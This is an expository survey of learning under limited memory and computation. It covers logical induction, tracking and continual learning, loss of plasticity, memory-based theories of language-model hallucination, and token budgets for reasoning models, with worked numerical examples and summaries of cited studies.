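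Garrabrant and colleagues reply that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their theory with *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No computer can run it exactly, but its idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalising complicated ones is common in machine learning. They suggest that a few very fast traders in a limited field, with approximate prices, might do well in practice, but they did not test this.

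Oesterheld and colleagues argue that there can be no theory of how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. They think the most one can ask of an agent is that it eventually learns to do well on the problems it keeps meeting.

Solomonoff induction does have learning rates. If the shortest program that prints a sequence of bits is k bits long, the amounts by which the method's probability for each correct next bit falls short of 1 add up to at most about 0.69 × k plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) derives rates for sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern, such as when every second bit repeats the one before. These rates limit the number of errors but not the number of computing steps needed to avoid them.

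For a fixed list of hypotheses, the auction limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by any given round. Wealth never becomes negative, so the total excess is at most the starting wealth plus all the allowances so far. In the example with two hypotheses, this comes to about 3.8 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.004 per round. The cautious hypothesis always earns the reward it promises, so it always has enough wealth to bid 0.6, and the agent's estimate is never lower than that. The agent must therefore have earned at least 0.596 per round on average, whatever the digits were. The computation per round stays roughly constant, because the agent runs each hypothesis on the list once. But a longer list requires more computation in every round, and the guarantee is of little use if no hypothesis on the list reliably earns a good reward.

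## A small learner in a world too large to store

A learner with room for only a few hypotheses may have none that describes its world well. In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued that this is the normal case. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in University of Edinburgh lecture slides. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, Sutton reasons that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. A learner can therefore have only a rough model of its world, and the best rough model depends on which part of the world it is in. Javed and Sutton conclude that a learner should keep adapting instead of settling on a final answer.

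This can be true even if the world follows fixed rules. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that predicts electricity prices in a world with two seasons. Suppose the price is always 40 in summer and 60 in winter. A program that knows the season and can store both prices only has to learn them once. A program with room for only one price is off by 10 every day if it settles on 50. If it keeps storing the latest price instead, it is off by 20 on the two days a year when the season changes and right on all the others.

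Leung's learners face a single fixed truth, so they can benefit from permanently ignoring some possibilities. The electricity program also ignores one season, but only until that season returns. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the stricter view that researchers should study environments in which no fixed way of acting could be optimal for any learner.

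### Tracking a drifting quantity

Researchers call this kind of constant adjustment *tracking*. In the simplest case, the learner stores one number, its estimate U of some quantity, and corrects it after each observation Y:

new U = U + k × (Y − U)

Here k is the weight on the new observation. Suppose the quantity moves at each step by a random amount with variance 0.01, and each observation has a random error with variance 1. Let v be the average squared error of the estimate. By the time of the next observation, drift has raised it to v + 0.01, and the best weight is

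k = (v + 0.01) / (v + 0.01 + 1)

With this weight, the average squared error after the observation is equal to k. The process therefore settles when v = k, which gives

k² / (1 − k) = 0.01

and so k is about 0.095. At this weight, an observation loses half its influence in about seven steps. If the quantity is fixed, the right-hand side is zero and the best weight falls towards zero. The learner then simply averages everything it has seen, giving the nth observation a weight of 1/n.

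| Weight on each new observation | Average squared error, drifting quantity | Average squared error, fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 1/n, after 1,000 observations | 3.3 | 0.001 |

The last row also shows how a false assumption can ruin calibration. A learner that averages all its observations because it assumes the quantity is fixed will report a typical error of about 0.03 after 1,000 observations. If the quantity is drifting, the learner's actual typical error is about 1.8 and grows the longer it runs.

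Kumar and colleagues study a similar problem in which the learner can store its estimate only to a limited precision. Treating the rounding errors as random noise, they prove that the best weight is the same for every memory limit. Less memory makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't change how fast the learner should discard old observations.

A learner that doesn't know the rate of drift can set the weight by watching its own errors. If the weight is too low, the estimate lags and tends to miss on the same side several times in a row, while if it is too high, the estimate follows noise and the errors tend to alternate between sides. Kumar and colleagues adapt an existing method for adjusting the weight automatically, but they concede that their analysis leaves out the memory the adjustment needs, which is a small-scale case of Morton's metaresource catch.

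### Average reward under a limit on computation

Kumar and colleagues propose one goal for all learners of this kind, which is to earn the highest average reward in the long run without exceeding a fixed amount of computation per step. In symbols, the learner should maximise the value that

(1/T) × expected total reward over the first T steps

approaches as T grows. For a forecaster, the reward can be minus the log loss.

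Most tests of continual learning measure how well a system still performs on its old tasks. But an old task affects average reward only if it comes back. Even then, a learner that has forgotten the task loses little reward if it can relearn it quickly, like a software engineer who brushes up on a programming language at the start of a year-long project.

*Regret* is how much less a learner earns than it could have if it had known the relevant facts from the start. In much of machine-learning theory, regret per step shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. Kumar and colleagues use a guessing game to explain why regret per step can stay above zero when memory is short. The learner predicts the next bit of a sequence in which each bit differs from the one before with an unknown probability p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. A learner with plenty of memory can count the changes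 until it knows p. It is then right 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, or 85% on average.

A learner with a single bit of memory can't store both the latest bit and what it has learned about p. Kumar and colleagues have it store the latest bit and rely on the starting odds for p. The average value of p under those odds is 55%, so the learner always predicts a change and is right 55% of the time.

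They present this as the best one-bit rule, but a randomized rule does better. The learner stores its current guess instead. After a right guess, it predicts a change, and after a wrong one, it guesses at random. When p is 90%, the share r of right guesses satisfies r = 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), so r is 83%. When p is 20%, r is 38%, and the average of the two is 61%. No one-bit rule can reach 85%, however, so some regret remains however long the learner runs.

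The regret need not be large. The University of Edinburgh slides cite a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues that limits how far a simple learning method can fall behind the best unlimited agent. The limit depends on the size of the agent and the complexity of its environment.

Long-run average reward has the same weakness as the logical induction criterion, because no finite stretch of time affects it. A learner that wastes its first 10,000 steps can get the same score as one that doesn't. Kumar and colleagues reply that this matters less when there is always something new to learn. A slow learner then loses reward after every change, and these repeated losses lower the average.

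### Experiments on forgetting and relearning

To test these ideas, Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks on images of handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the pixels of its 400 images in one fixed way and shuffles the labels, so that a 3 might count as a 5. Knowledge from one task therefore helps little with another. The first task returns as every second task, and the others appear only once. At each step, the network receives 16 images and makes one small adjustment to its weights, using these images and 16 stored ones.

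One experiment compared a network with a memory of a million examples to one with a memory of a thousand. Each task lasted 2,000 steps, long enough for each network to see every image 80 times. The network with the smaller memory soon forgot the tasks that never returned, and the other remembered them much better, but the two networks had similar average accuracy.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues compared a network that kept everything with one that erased its weights and stored images after every task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, the erasing network did worse because it spent too much of each task relearning. When they lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse. The researchers then shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and finally 10. At 10 units, the erasing network did better, while the other network's accuracy declined over time.

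These results come from three runs per setting, and the timing favoured the erasing network, which restarted exactly when the task changed. Outside the laboratory, a learner would have to detect the change itself. The tasks are also artificial. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticise scrambled-image tests because the real world usually changes gradually.

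### Networks that can no longer learn

The decline of the smallest network is an example of *loss of plasticity*, in which long training makes a network worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, published a study of the problem in *Nature* in 2024. According to Sutton, a network starts with random weights, and their variety gives training many features to build on. Ordinary training gradually uses up this variety without replacing it.

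Variety can disappear in several ways. One involves the *ReLU*, a common kind of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative for every example, small changes to its weights no longer affect the network's output, so training has no information about how to correct the unit, and it keeps outputting zero. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backprop*, trains the network as usual but keeps introducing new units with random weights.

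Loss of plasticity is a failure of the second part of open-mindedness, the ability to revise beliefs. Some setting of the network's weights would still produce the right answer, so the network hasn't ruled it out, but new evidence no longer moves the weights there. The three-state coin learner is also slow to revise its beliefs, but its slowness keeps its error low, while loss of plasticity has no such benefit.

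In the 2026 interview, Sutton calls the opposite problem, in which new learning destroys old knowledge, "totally curable". In his proposed cure, the network would learn a step size for each weight along with the weight itself. Most weights would hardly move, so a new example would change only the relevant ones. Sutton hopes to combine this with continual backprop over the next couple of years, so the claim is still a forecast.

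Javed adds that developers can't simply apply such methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. Companies that update a model after release now tend to avoid the problem by pooling data from many users. According to Javed, the coding company Cursor does this with its model for suggesting the next lines of code. Pooling works for knowledge that users share, but not for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

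### Agents inside the world that computes them

Standard theories place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, is itself uncomputable, so it couldn't exist in any of the environments it considers. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead places the agent inside its environment.

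One of their examples of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can carry out any computation. An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells that exchanges inputs and outputs with the cells around it. A larger patch has more memory, but every agent is still smaller than its world because the grid is infinite.

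Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's ability to keep adapting by its *interactivity*. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

Both terms are small if the agent always does the same thing, and both are large and cancel out if it acts at random. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's own past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity.

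No program can calculate K in general, so in practice they compare two predictors of the agent's behaviour. One stays frozen as it is now, and the other keeps learning:

score = Σ (squared error of the frozen predictor − squared error of the learning predictor)

If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The agent therefore has to keep finding behaviour that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that any agent that stops learning falls short of the best score, but this follows largely from how they define the score and doesn't establish whether ordinary tasks reward constant learning. An agent can also have high interactivity without useful knowledge. One that records 1,000 coin tosses and later replays them would score about 1,000 bits on the original definition without being any better at predicting the next toss.

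In the experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, which a neural network chooses. The experiment compared ReLU networks with *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add. The deep linear network maintained its interactivity, even though stacking such layers doesn't increase the range of functions a network can represent. Its actions resembled a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Adding width to the linear network helped a little, but much less than adding depth.

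Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with earlier findings that linear networks avoid loss of plasticity. But the predictor in this experiment was also linear, which may favour agents whose behaviour a linear rule can predict for a while. The result is a reason to suspect a network's nonlinear parts when it stops adapting, but it doesn't justify building practical systems without them.

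### Limits set by hand

Lewandowski and colleagues turned to embedded agents because they object to limits set by an experimenter, which can be arbitrary. The amount of information in an agent's memory is also hard to measure and limit outside simple examples. And a fixed limit prevents researchers from making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

The argument for such limits is that the problem disappears without them. A program with unlimited memory and computation could store every observation and retrain from scratch after each new one, so it would never lose old knowledge or the ability to learn. According to a summary by Amii, a research institute in Alberta, Javed showed in a talk that methods that work well in oversized networks can fail in a big world. He concluded that methods that learn continually with little computation are promising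 there.

In their 2024 paper, Kumar and colleagues combine a capacity limit with a requirement on the test world, namely that extra capacity must always remain valuable. The lowest achievable error should be proportional to

1 / c^k

where c is the agent's capacity and k is a positive constant. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. In many simpler problems, the error shrinks exponentially with capacity, so a moderately large agent has almost nothing left to gain. A test that meets the requirement lets researchers study small agents cheaply and still learn something about large ones.

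The embedded account explains why growth never removes the limit. But an engineer whose robot has a particular processor needs to know how to use it, and a limit set by hand is the right model for that. The limit should match whichever resource is scarce. Kumar and colleagues deliberately leave the limit unspecified in their general framework, because the bottleneck may be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors.

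### Telling useful forgetting from damage

Forgetting makes room for new knowledge and stops old evidence from distorting current estimates. The 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues gives a way to work out its price. They measure a learner's error by how far its predictions fall short of those it could make with its whole history, and they divide the error into two parts:

- *Forgetting* is information about the future that was in the old memory but is missing from both the new memory and the latest observation.
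- *Implasticity* is information about the future that was in the latest observation but never entered the memory.

Information that doesn't help predict the future counts towards neither kind of error. When the electricity program overwrites the summer price in autumn, it makes one bad prediction in spring as a result, whereas refusing to store the winter price would cause a bad prediction every day until then. With room for only one price, it can't avoid both kinds of error, so it should accept the smaller one. It also remains open-minded about summer, because it can relearn the old price in a day.

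A learner can't calculate these quantities directly, because they depend on what happens in the future. But designers can estimate them by running copies of the learner on the same data, much as the digit experiments did. If a copy with more memory does no better, what the original forgot was not worth keeping. If a copy that has been erased and restarted soon overtakes the original, the original has lost plasticity.

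A learner can estimate while running how often it needs a piece of knowledge and how long relearning takes. Suppose it needs something once every 1,000 steps, and relearning takes 20 steps that lose one point each. Forgetting it then loses 20/1,000 = 0.02 points per step on average. If using that memory for something else would gain more than 0.02 points per step, the learner should forget.

How long new information stays valid also matters. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a learner earns a point whenever the coin it tosses lands heads. One coin lands heads 80% of the time. The other always lands on the same side, but the learner doesn't know which, and at each step someone may replace it with a new coin of the same kind. If the chance of replacement is 0.1%, the learner should test the second coin from time to time. A failed test loses 0.8 points on average, while a successful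 one gains an extra 0.2 points per toss for about 1,000 tosses. If the chance is 99.9%, testing is pointless because the result is out of date almost immediately. A learner that doesn't know the replacement rate should use some of its budget to estimate it.

These estimates are least reliable for rare emergencies. A robot that has forgotten what to do in a fire can't relearn it during the fire, and it may never have seen enough fires to estimate how often they happen. Designers should store such knowledge where later learning can't overwrite it, even if this leaves less memory for everything else.

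## A language model that cannot store every fact

A *language model* is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its long-term memory consists of its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, so a model with a fixed number of parameters has a fixed amount of memory. Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A model can fail on such a question because the fact was missing from its training text, or because the fact was there but the model had no room to store it.

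### Facts without a pattern

Some facts follow from rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. But no rule gives a person's phone number, so a model can only memorise it. The same is true of birthdays and most identification numbers.

A learner needs about log₂(u/n) + 1.44 bits per fact to pick out n true claims from u equally plausible ones, as long as the true claims are rare. For example, if 10,000 of the 10^13 possible 13-digit numbers are valid, storing the valid ones exactly takes about 31 bits each.

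In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) measured how much information small Transformers can store. (The Transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) Networks trained from scratch on random strings stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li. Guo and Li also adapted an existing model with 2 billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each.

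A deployed model has much less room for facts than its size suggests, because grammar and reasoning use the same parameters and the model tends to learn frequent patterns first. Guo and Li cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. A model with 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in its training text. One with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, but still wrote grammatical profiles.

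### Recognising facts with too little memory

Guo and Li treat judging a fact as a *membership test*. They imagine a huge collection of plausible claims, of which a small random set is true and the rest are false. The learner sees all the true claims in training and must then give any claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its mistakes therefore can't result from facts missing from its training.

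The memory this takes depends on how differently the learner scores facts and non-facts. Let P(s) be the share of facts that get the score s, and Q(s) the share of non-facts that get it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two is

D = Σ P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s))

D is the logarithm of how many times more often facts get a given score than non-facts do, averaged over the facts. Guo and Li prove that when facts are a tiny share of all claims, the learner needs at least D bits per fact, and the best possible learner needs hardly more.

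In the simplest case, the learner accepts every fact and one non-fact in 16. Then D = log₂(1 ÷ 1/16) = 4 bits. To see why four bits are enough, imagine an endless list of random rules, each of which accepts any given claim with probability 1/16. A rule accepts all n facts with probability 1/16^n, so the learner will find one that does after trying about 16^n rules. It then only has to store that rule's position in the list, which takes about 4n bits. The rule also accepts one in 16 of all other claims, and nothing in the learner's memory distinguishes these from the facts. (The search would take an absurd amount of computation, but the theorem only concerns memory.)

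With the same four bits per fact, the learner could instead recognise fewer facts and accept fewer falsehoods. These are the best achievable combinations, with the log loss for a test in which half the claims are facts:

| Facts accepted | Non-facts accepted | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 0.119 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.481 |

The learner is calibrated in all three rows, but its log loss is lowest in the row where it accepts the most falsehoods. When it forgets half the facts, it accepts almost no falsehoods, but a third of the claims it rejects are true, so to stay calibrated it has to be unsure about every claim it rejects.

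Guo and Li prove that under log loss, the best learner always gives every fact the same high score, and gives each non-fact either that score or zero. Scores in between would be wasteful. For example, if no fact scores 0.5, the learner can lower every non-fact with that score to zero. This reduces its loss without using more memory.

No confidence threshold can filter out these hallucinations without also rejecting the facts. To get the results in the bottom row of the table, a designer has to train for them. If the learner in the top row randomly rejected half of what it now accepts, it would still accept 3.1% of non-facts, about 32 times as many as in the bottom row.

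### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory using 15,145 random 15-letter strings as the facts. They trained networks with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to tell these facts from other random strings. At every step, the networks saw all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts. Storing the facts exactly would take about 58 bits each, but the networks had room for roughly one to four bits per fact.

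As the theory predicts, the networks gave some non-facts scores as high as those of facts. They used about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. When Guo and Li gave mistakes on facts more weight in training, the networks recognised facts better but accepted many more non-facts and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest emphasising the rejection of non-facts. When mistakes on facts had little weight, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out, which the theory does not predict.

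They then adapted the language model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more memory than the minimum. Its prior knowledge made training faster but did not noticeably reduce the memory it needed. In one ISBN run, it stored 3.44 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an ideal learner that accepted every fact would also accept 9% of non-facts.

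### Calibration depends on the mix of questions

Suppose the learner with four bits per fact gives every claim it accepts the same score. If people ask it about 16 facts and 16 non-facts, it accepts all the facts and, on average, one non-fact. Of the 17 claims it accepts, 16 are true, so the calibrated score is 16/17, or 94%. If people ask about 16 facts and 160 non-facts, it accepts the 16 facts and, on average, 10 non-facts, so the calibrated score is 16/26, or 62%.

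A learner that always reports 94% is therefore calibrated on the first set of questions and badly overconfident on the second, although its memory is the same and it accepts the same share of non-facts. For 94% to be calibrated on the second set, the learner could accept only one non-fact in 160, which would take 7.3 bits per fact. A designer who knows the mix of facts and non-facts can lower the score to 62% without using more memory, but this doesn't help anyone tell the 16 facts from the 10 falsehoods. An evaluator who reports a model's calibration on factual questions should therefore also report how many of the test claims were false.

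### Hallucination from rare facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a minimum hallucination rate, but from limited evidence rather than limited memory. Their model generates statements instead of judging them. They call it calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average.

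Suppose a model learns from social media posts about who ate what and where, and half the posts contain a fact that appears only once. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses. About half of future posts will therefore contain facts that weren't in the training data. To be calibrated, the model must give about half its probability to unseen statements. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so about half of what it generates will be false.

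Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and Vempala prove that with a probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term can make the bound useless. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays this term is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound then means nothing unless more than 82% of birthdays appear only once. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result in this form: a calibrated model is certain to hallucinate if the share of unseen facts exceeds an error term of this kind. It also derives further lower bounds that complement this one.

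The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues gives a much tighter bound and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. With 100 million training examples, 20% of which contain a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong.

This result applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, which rewards them for predicting text. Kalai and Vempala expect later training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration, and GPT-4 did become less calibrated on a multiple-choice test after such training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model, so that it concentrated on facts it had learned well, reduced hallucination. It also reports that the strength of these effects varied greatly between models, so the bound does not predict a model's actual hallucination rate.

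The two theories imply different remedies. In Kalai and Vempala's theory, extra memory would not help, but there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts it saw more than once. In Guo and Li's, the model sees every fact but hallucinates because it has too little memory. Both causes can operate in the same model. Kalai and Vempala note that references to published articles usually appear many times in the training text, and suggest that limited capacity may be one reason models invent them.

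They also mean different things by calibration. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that scores every truth 1 and every falsehood 0 is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense and never accepts a falsehood. So the claim that "calibrated language models must hallucinate" is false in that sense, which is also the sense used for the 94% and 62% above.

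### Blurred answers

In September 2026, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combined missing evidence and missing memory in one formula. Their learner faces N questions, each with K equally likely answers. It sees the answers to M of them and can store B bits. They prove that

error ≥ (M/N) × d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

where d(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per answer. The first part of the sum comes from facts that the learner saw but stored badly, and the second from guesses about facts that it never saw.

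Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner has 160 bits of memory. Storing one answer perfectly takes 3.32 bits, so the learner can store 48. If it guesses the rest, its error rate is 89.1%. If it instead spreads its memory over 2,000 answers, it gets 79% of those wrong, but its overall error rate falls to 85.5%. A learner that has to answer every question should therefore store a little information about many answers rather than store a few perfectly.

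Wang and colleagues tested real models by teaching them invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA on the model Qwen3-8B and varied its *rank*, a setting that determines how many parameters it adds. Random guessing gives an error of 90%, so one can estimate how many facts the model knew by assuming that it knew some perfectly and guessed the rest. The table gives the error, with this estimate in brackets:

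| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% (480) | 3.2% (490) | 2.1% (500) |
| 2,048 | 11.8% (1,780) | 4.7% (1,940) | 3.0% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70.4% (1,780) | 38.2% (4,710) | 10.5% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88.4% (510) | 86.2% (1,210) | 71.2% (5,990) |

More parameters clearly helped. But limited memory can't be the whole explanation, because the rank-4 model stored far fewer facts after training on 28,672 facts than on 2,048. An ideal learner would have ignored the extra facts, much as Leung's learner ignores blue. New facts may have interfered with old ones, or the model may have needed more training.

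### Rules that compete with facts

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues, including Anxin Guo of Guo and Li, derived the same trade-off for random facts by another route. A learner that has R nats of information per fact (a nat is 1.44 bits) and accepts every fact must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of non-facts. At four bits, or 2.77 nats, per fact, that fraction is again one in 16.

They then add rules that the model must learn with the same memory. For instance, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a rule about family relations implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Suppose a model has 50,000 bits for 10,000 random facts. Without rules, it has five bits per fact and can limit false acceptances to one in 32. If the rules take up 10,000 bits, it has four bits per fact and the limit rises to one in 16.

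To test this, Xu and colleagues trained Transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on networks of such relations. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more falsehoods about the basic facts than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256, even though all were trained on the same number of facts. Larger models handled both the facts and the rules better.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the error was 9.1% when 8,192 questions depended on only 820 independent facts, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. In their theory, the learner already knows how to derive one answer from another, so dependence between answers can reduce the memory needed but never increase it. A learner that has to discover the rules must also store them, so they save memory only when they take up less space than the information they replace.

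### Knowing when to decline

Kalai and colleagues argue that models can eliminate hallucination by abstaining. Their example is a program that uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. On this view, hallucinations persist largely because most tests reward guessing.

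Guo and Li's theorem implies that informed abstention takes memory. A model that declines every question needs no memory, but it is useless. The program in the example never makes mistakes because its database lists exactly which questions it can answer. A learner with four bits for each of the 10,000 valid 13-digit numbers could also avoid all false acceptances, but only by storing about 12% of the numbers exactly and rejecting everything else. With longer numbers, that share would be smaller.

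Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. In their example, a learner that stores 48 answers perfectly can answer those 48 questions, decline the other 4,952 and never be wrong. But their calculation omits the memory needed to record which 48 questions the learner can answer. An exact list takes about 387 bits, more than twice as many as the answers take.

A four-bit membership test uses less memory, about 192 bits for the 48 questions, but it wrongly accepts about 310 of the others. If the learner guesses on those, it gives about 358 answers, and only about 79 are right. So a learner with perfect answers to some questions can still give mostly wrong answers if it can't recognise which questions those are.

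### How far the assumptions hold

Real facts are rarely completely random. An ISBN's opening digits identify the publisher and its region, so a model can reject many false ISBNs without memorising individual ones. Guo and Li's false ISBNs had real opening digits and valid check digits, so a model could reject few of them this way. The memory limit therefore applies to falsehoods that a model can't rule out by their form.

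The assumption of a closed set matters more. In Guo and Li's model, the learner has seen every true claim, so it can safely give a rejected claim a score of zero. A real model's training text leaves out some true claims, and if the model gives one of them zero, its log loss is infinite and it has ruled out that claim for good. An open-minded model would have to leave unseen claims some probability, and Kalai and Vempala's argument starts from that requirement.

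The theorem also assumes that facts are very rare, but this assumption seems to matter little. Guo and Li ran a version in which facts made up 0.3%, 3% or 30% of all possible strings. The networks used 12% to 20% more memory than the minimum at 0.3% and 3%, and 40% to 45% more at 30%.

It is less certain whether ordinary training comes close to the optimum. Guo and Li trained their networks only to tell facts from non-facts, using labelled examples of both. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, which seldom includes lists of non-facts such as false phone numbers. The experiments show that networks can come close to the theoretical limit, but not that commercial chatbots do, or that limited memory causes most of their hallucinations.

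### Retrieval as extra memory

*Retrieval* means letting a model look things up in an outside source, such as a database or the web, while it answers. Storing facts outside the model takes little memory. A compressed list of the 10,000 valid 13-digit numbers would take up about 40 kilobytes, and a program could use it to check any number without error. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database can help even if it contains only facts from the training text because, as Guo and Li explain, the model no longer has to fit those facts into its parameters. This argument is still theoretical, since neither Guo and Li nor Wang and colleagues tested retrieval.

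Retrieval also has limits. The model has to find the right entry, judge whether the source is reliable and use what it finds. Wang and colleagues put many facts into models' prompts and asked about some near the middle, using different wording from the prompt. The models made more mistakes as the number of facts grew. According to OpenAI, some questions can't be answered even with a search.

Deciding when to search is another membership test. A model that searches only when it is unsure will not check the falsehoods it mistakes for facts, which were one in 16 in the simplest case. Deciding by the type of question is safer. A model can recognise a request for a phone number, a birthday or a reference without remembering individual facts, so it can look up every such answer, however confident it is. This requires more searches, including many for facts that the model had stored correctly.

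## A reasoning model with a limit on its thinking tokens

A language model that has not stored an answer may still be able to work it out. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. It generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on the text so far. Once it has written that 17 × 20 is 340, for example, it can use that number to work out 17 × 23. This working, called a *chain of thought* or *thinking trace*, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers typically train such a model by giving it problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the traces that lead to correct answers.

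A *token budget* is the largest number of tokens a model may generate while working on a question. Because each token takes computation, the budget limits how much the model can compute, but it doesn't change the model's stored knowledge. The number of tokens is a rough measure of computation, because a larger model does more computation per token. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models and converted their token counts into running times on real devices. Medium-sized models often did best under tight deadlines, and larger ones overtook them as the deadlines got longer.

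### How to impose a budget

The crudest method is to cut the model off when it reaches the limit, but it may not have stated an answer yet. Sun and colleagues compared this with interrupting the model 25 tokens early and inserting a message that begins "Time's Up!" and asks for the final answer. On two sets of maths problems, the early interruption gave better results when the limit was low, because a model can often give the right answer from incomplete working.

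Writing down an answer early also helps. When Sun and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-32B to reason step by step within 150 tokens, it solved 56.3% of a set of grade-school problems. When they asked it to answer quickly and then check and revise, it solved 88.8%. The second prompt makes the model behave more like an anytime algorithm.

Another method is to state the limit in the prompt, but Sun and colleagues cite evidence that models often exceed such limits or perform worse under them. Developers can also build in a control over the amount of thinking. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes the low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort in the GPT-OSS models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a maximum number of thinking tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 takes no manual budget and sets the length of its own thinking, according to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical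 Proofs* (2026).

### How to read a model's confidence

A model gives a probability to each token it generates, but these probabilities reflect wording as well as content. A model may split probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" even when it has no uncertainty about the capital. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities. Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but asking five times uses about five times as many tokens.

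Most of the studies below ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. This takes only a few tokens and works with any model, but the stated number is generated text and may reflect how coherent the reasoning sounds instead of how likely the answer is to be right.

### Does longer thinking improve calibration?

The evidence conflicts on whether thinking improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improves over the course of a chain of thought. Ordinary language models also became better calibrated, on two datasets and three measures of calibration, after seeing three examples of slow, deliberate reasoning about trivia questions. Qwen3, which can answer with or without thinking, was significantly better calibrated with thinking.

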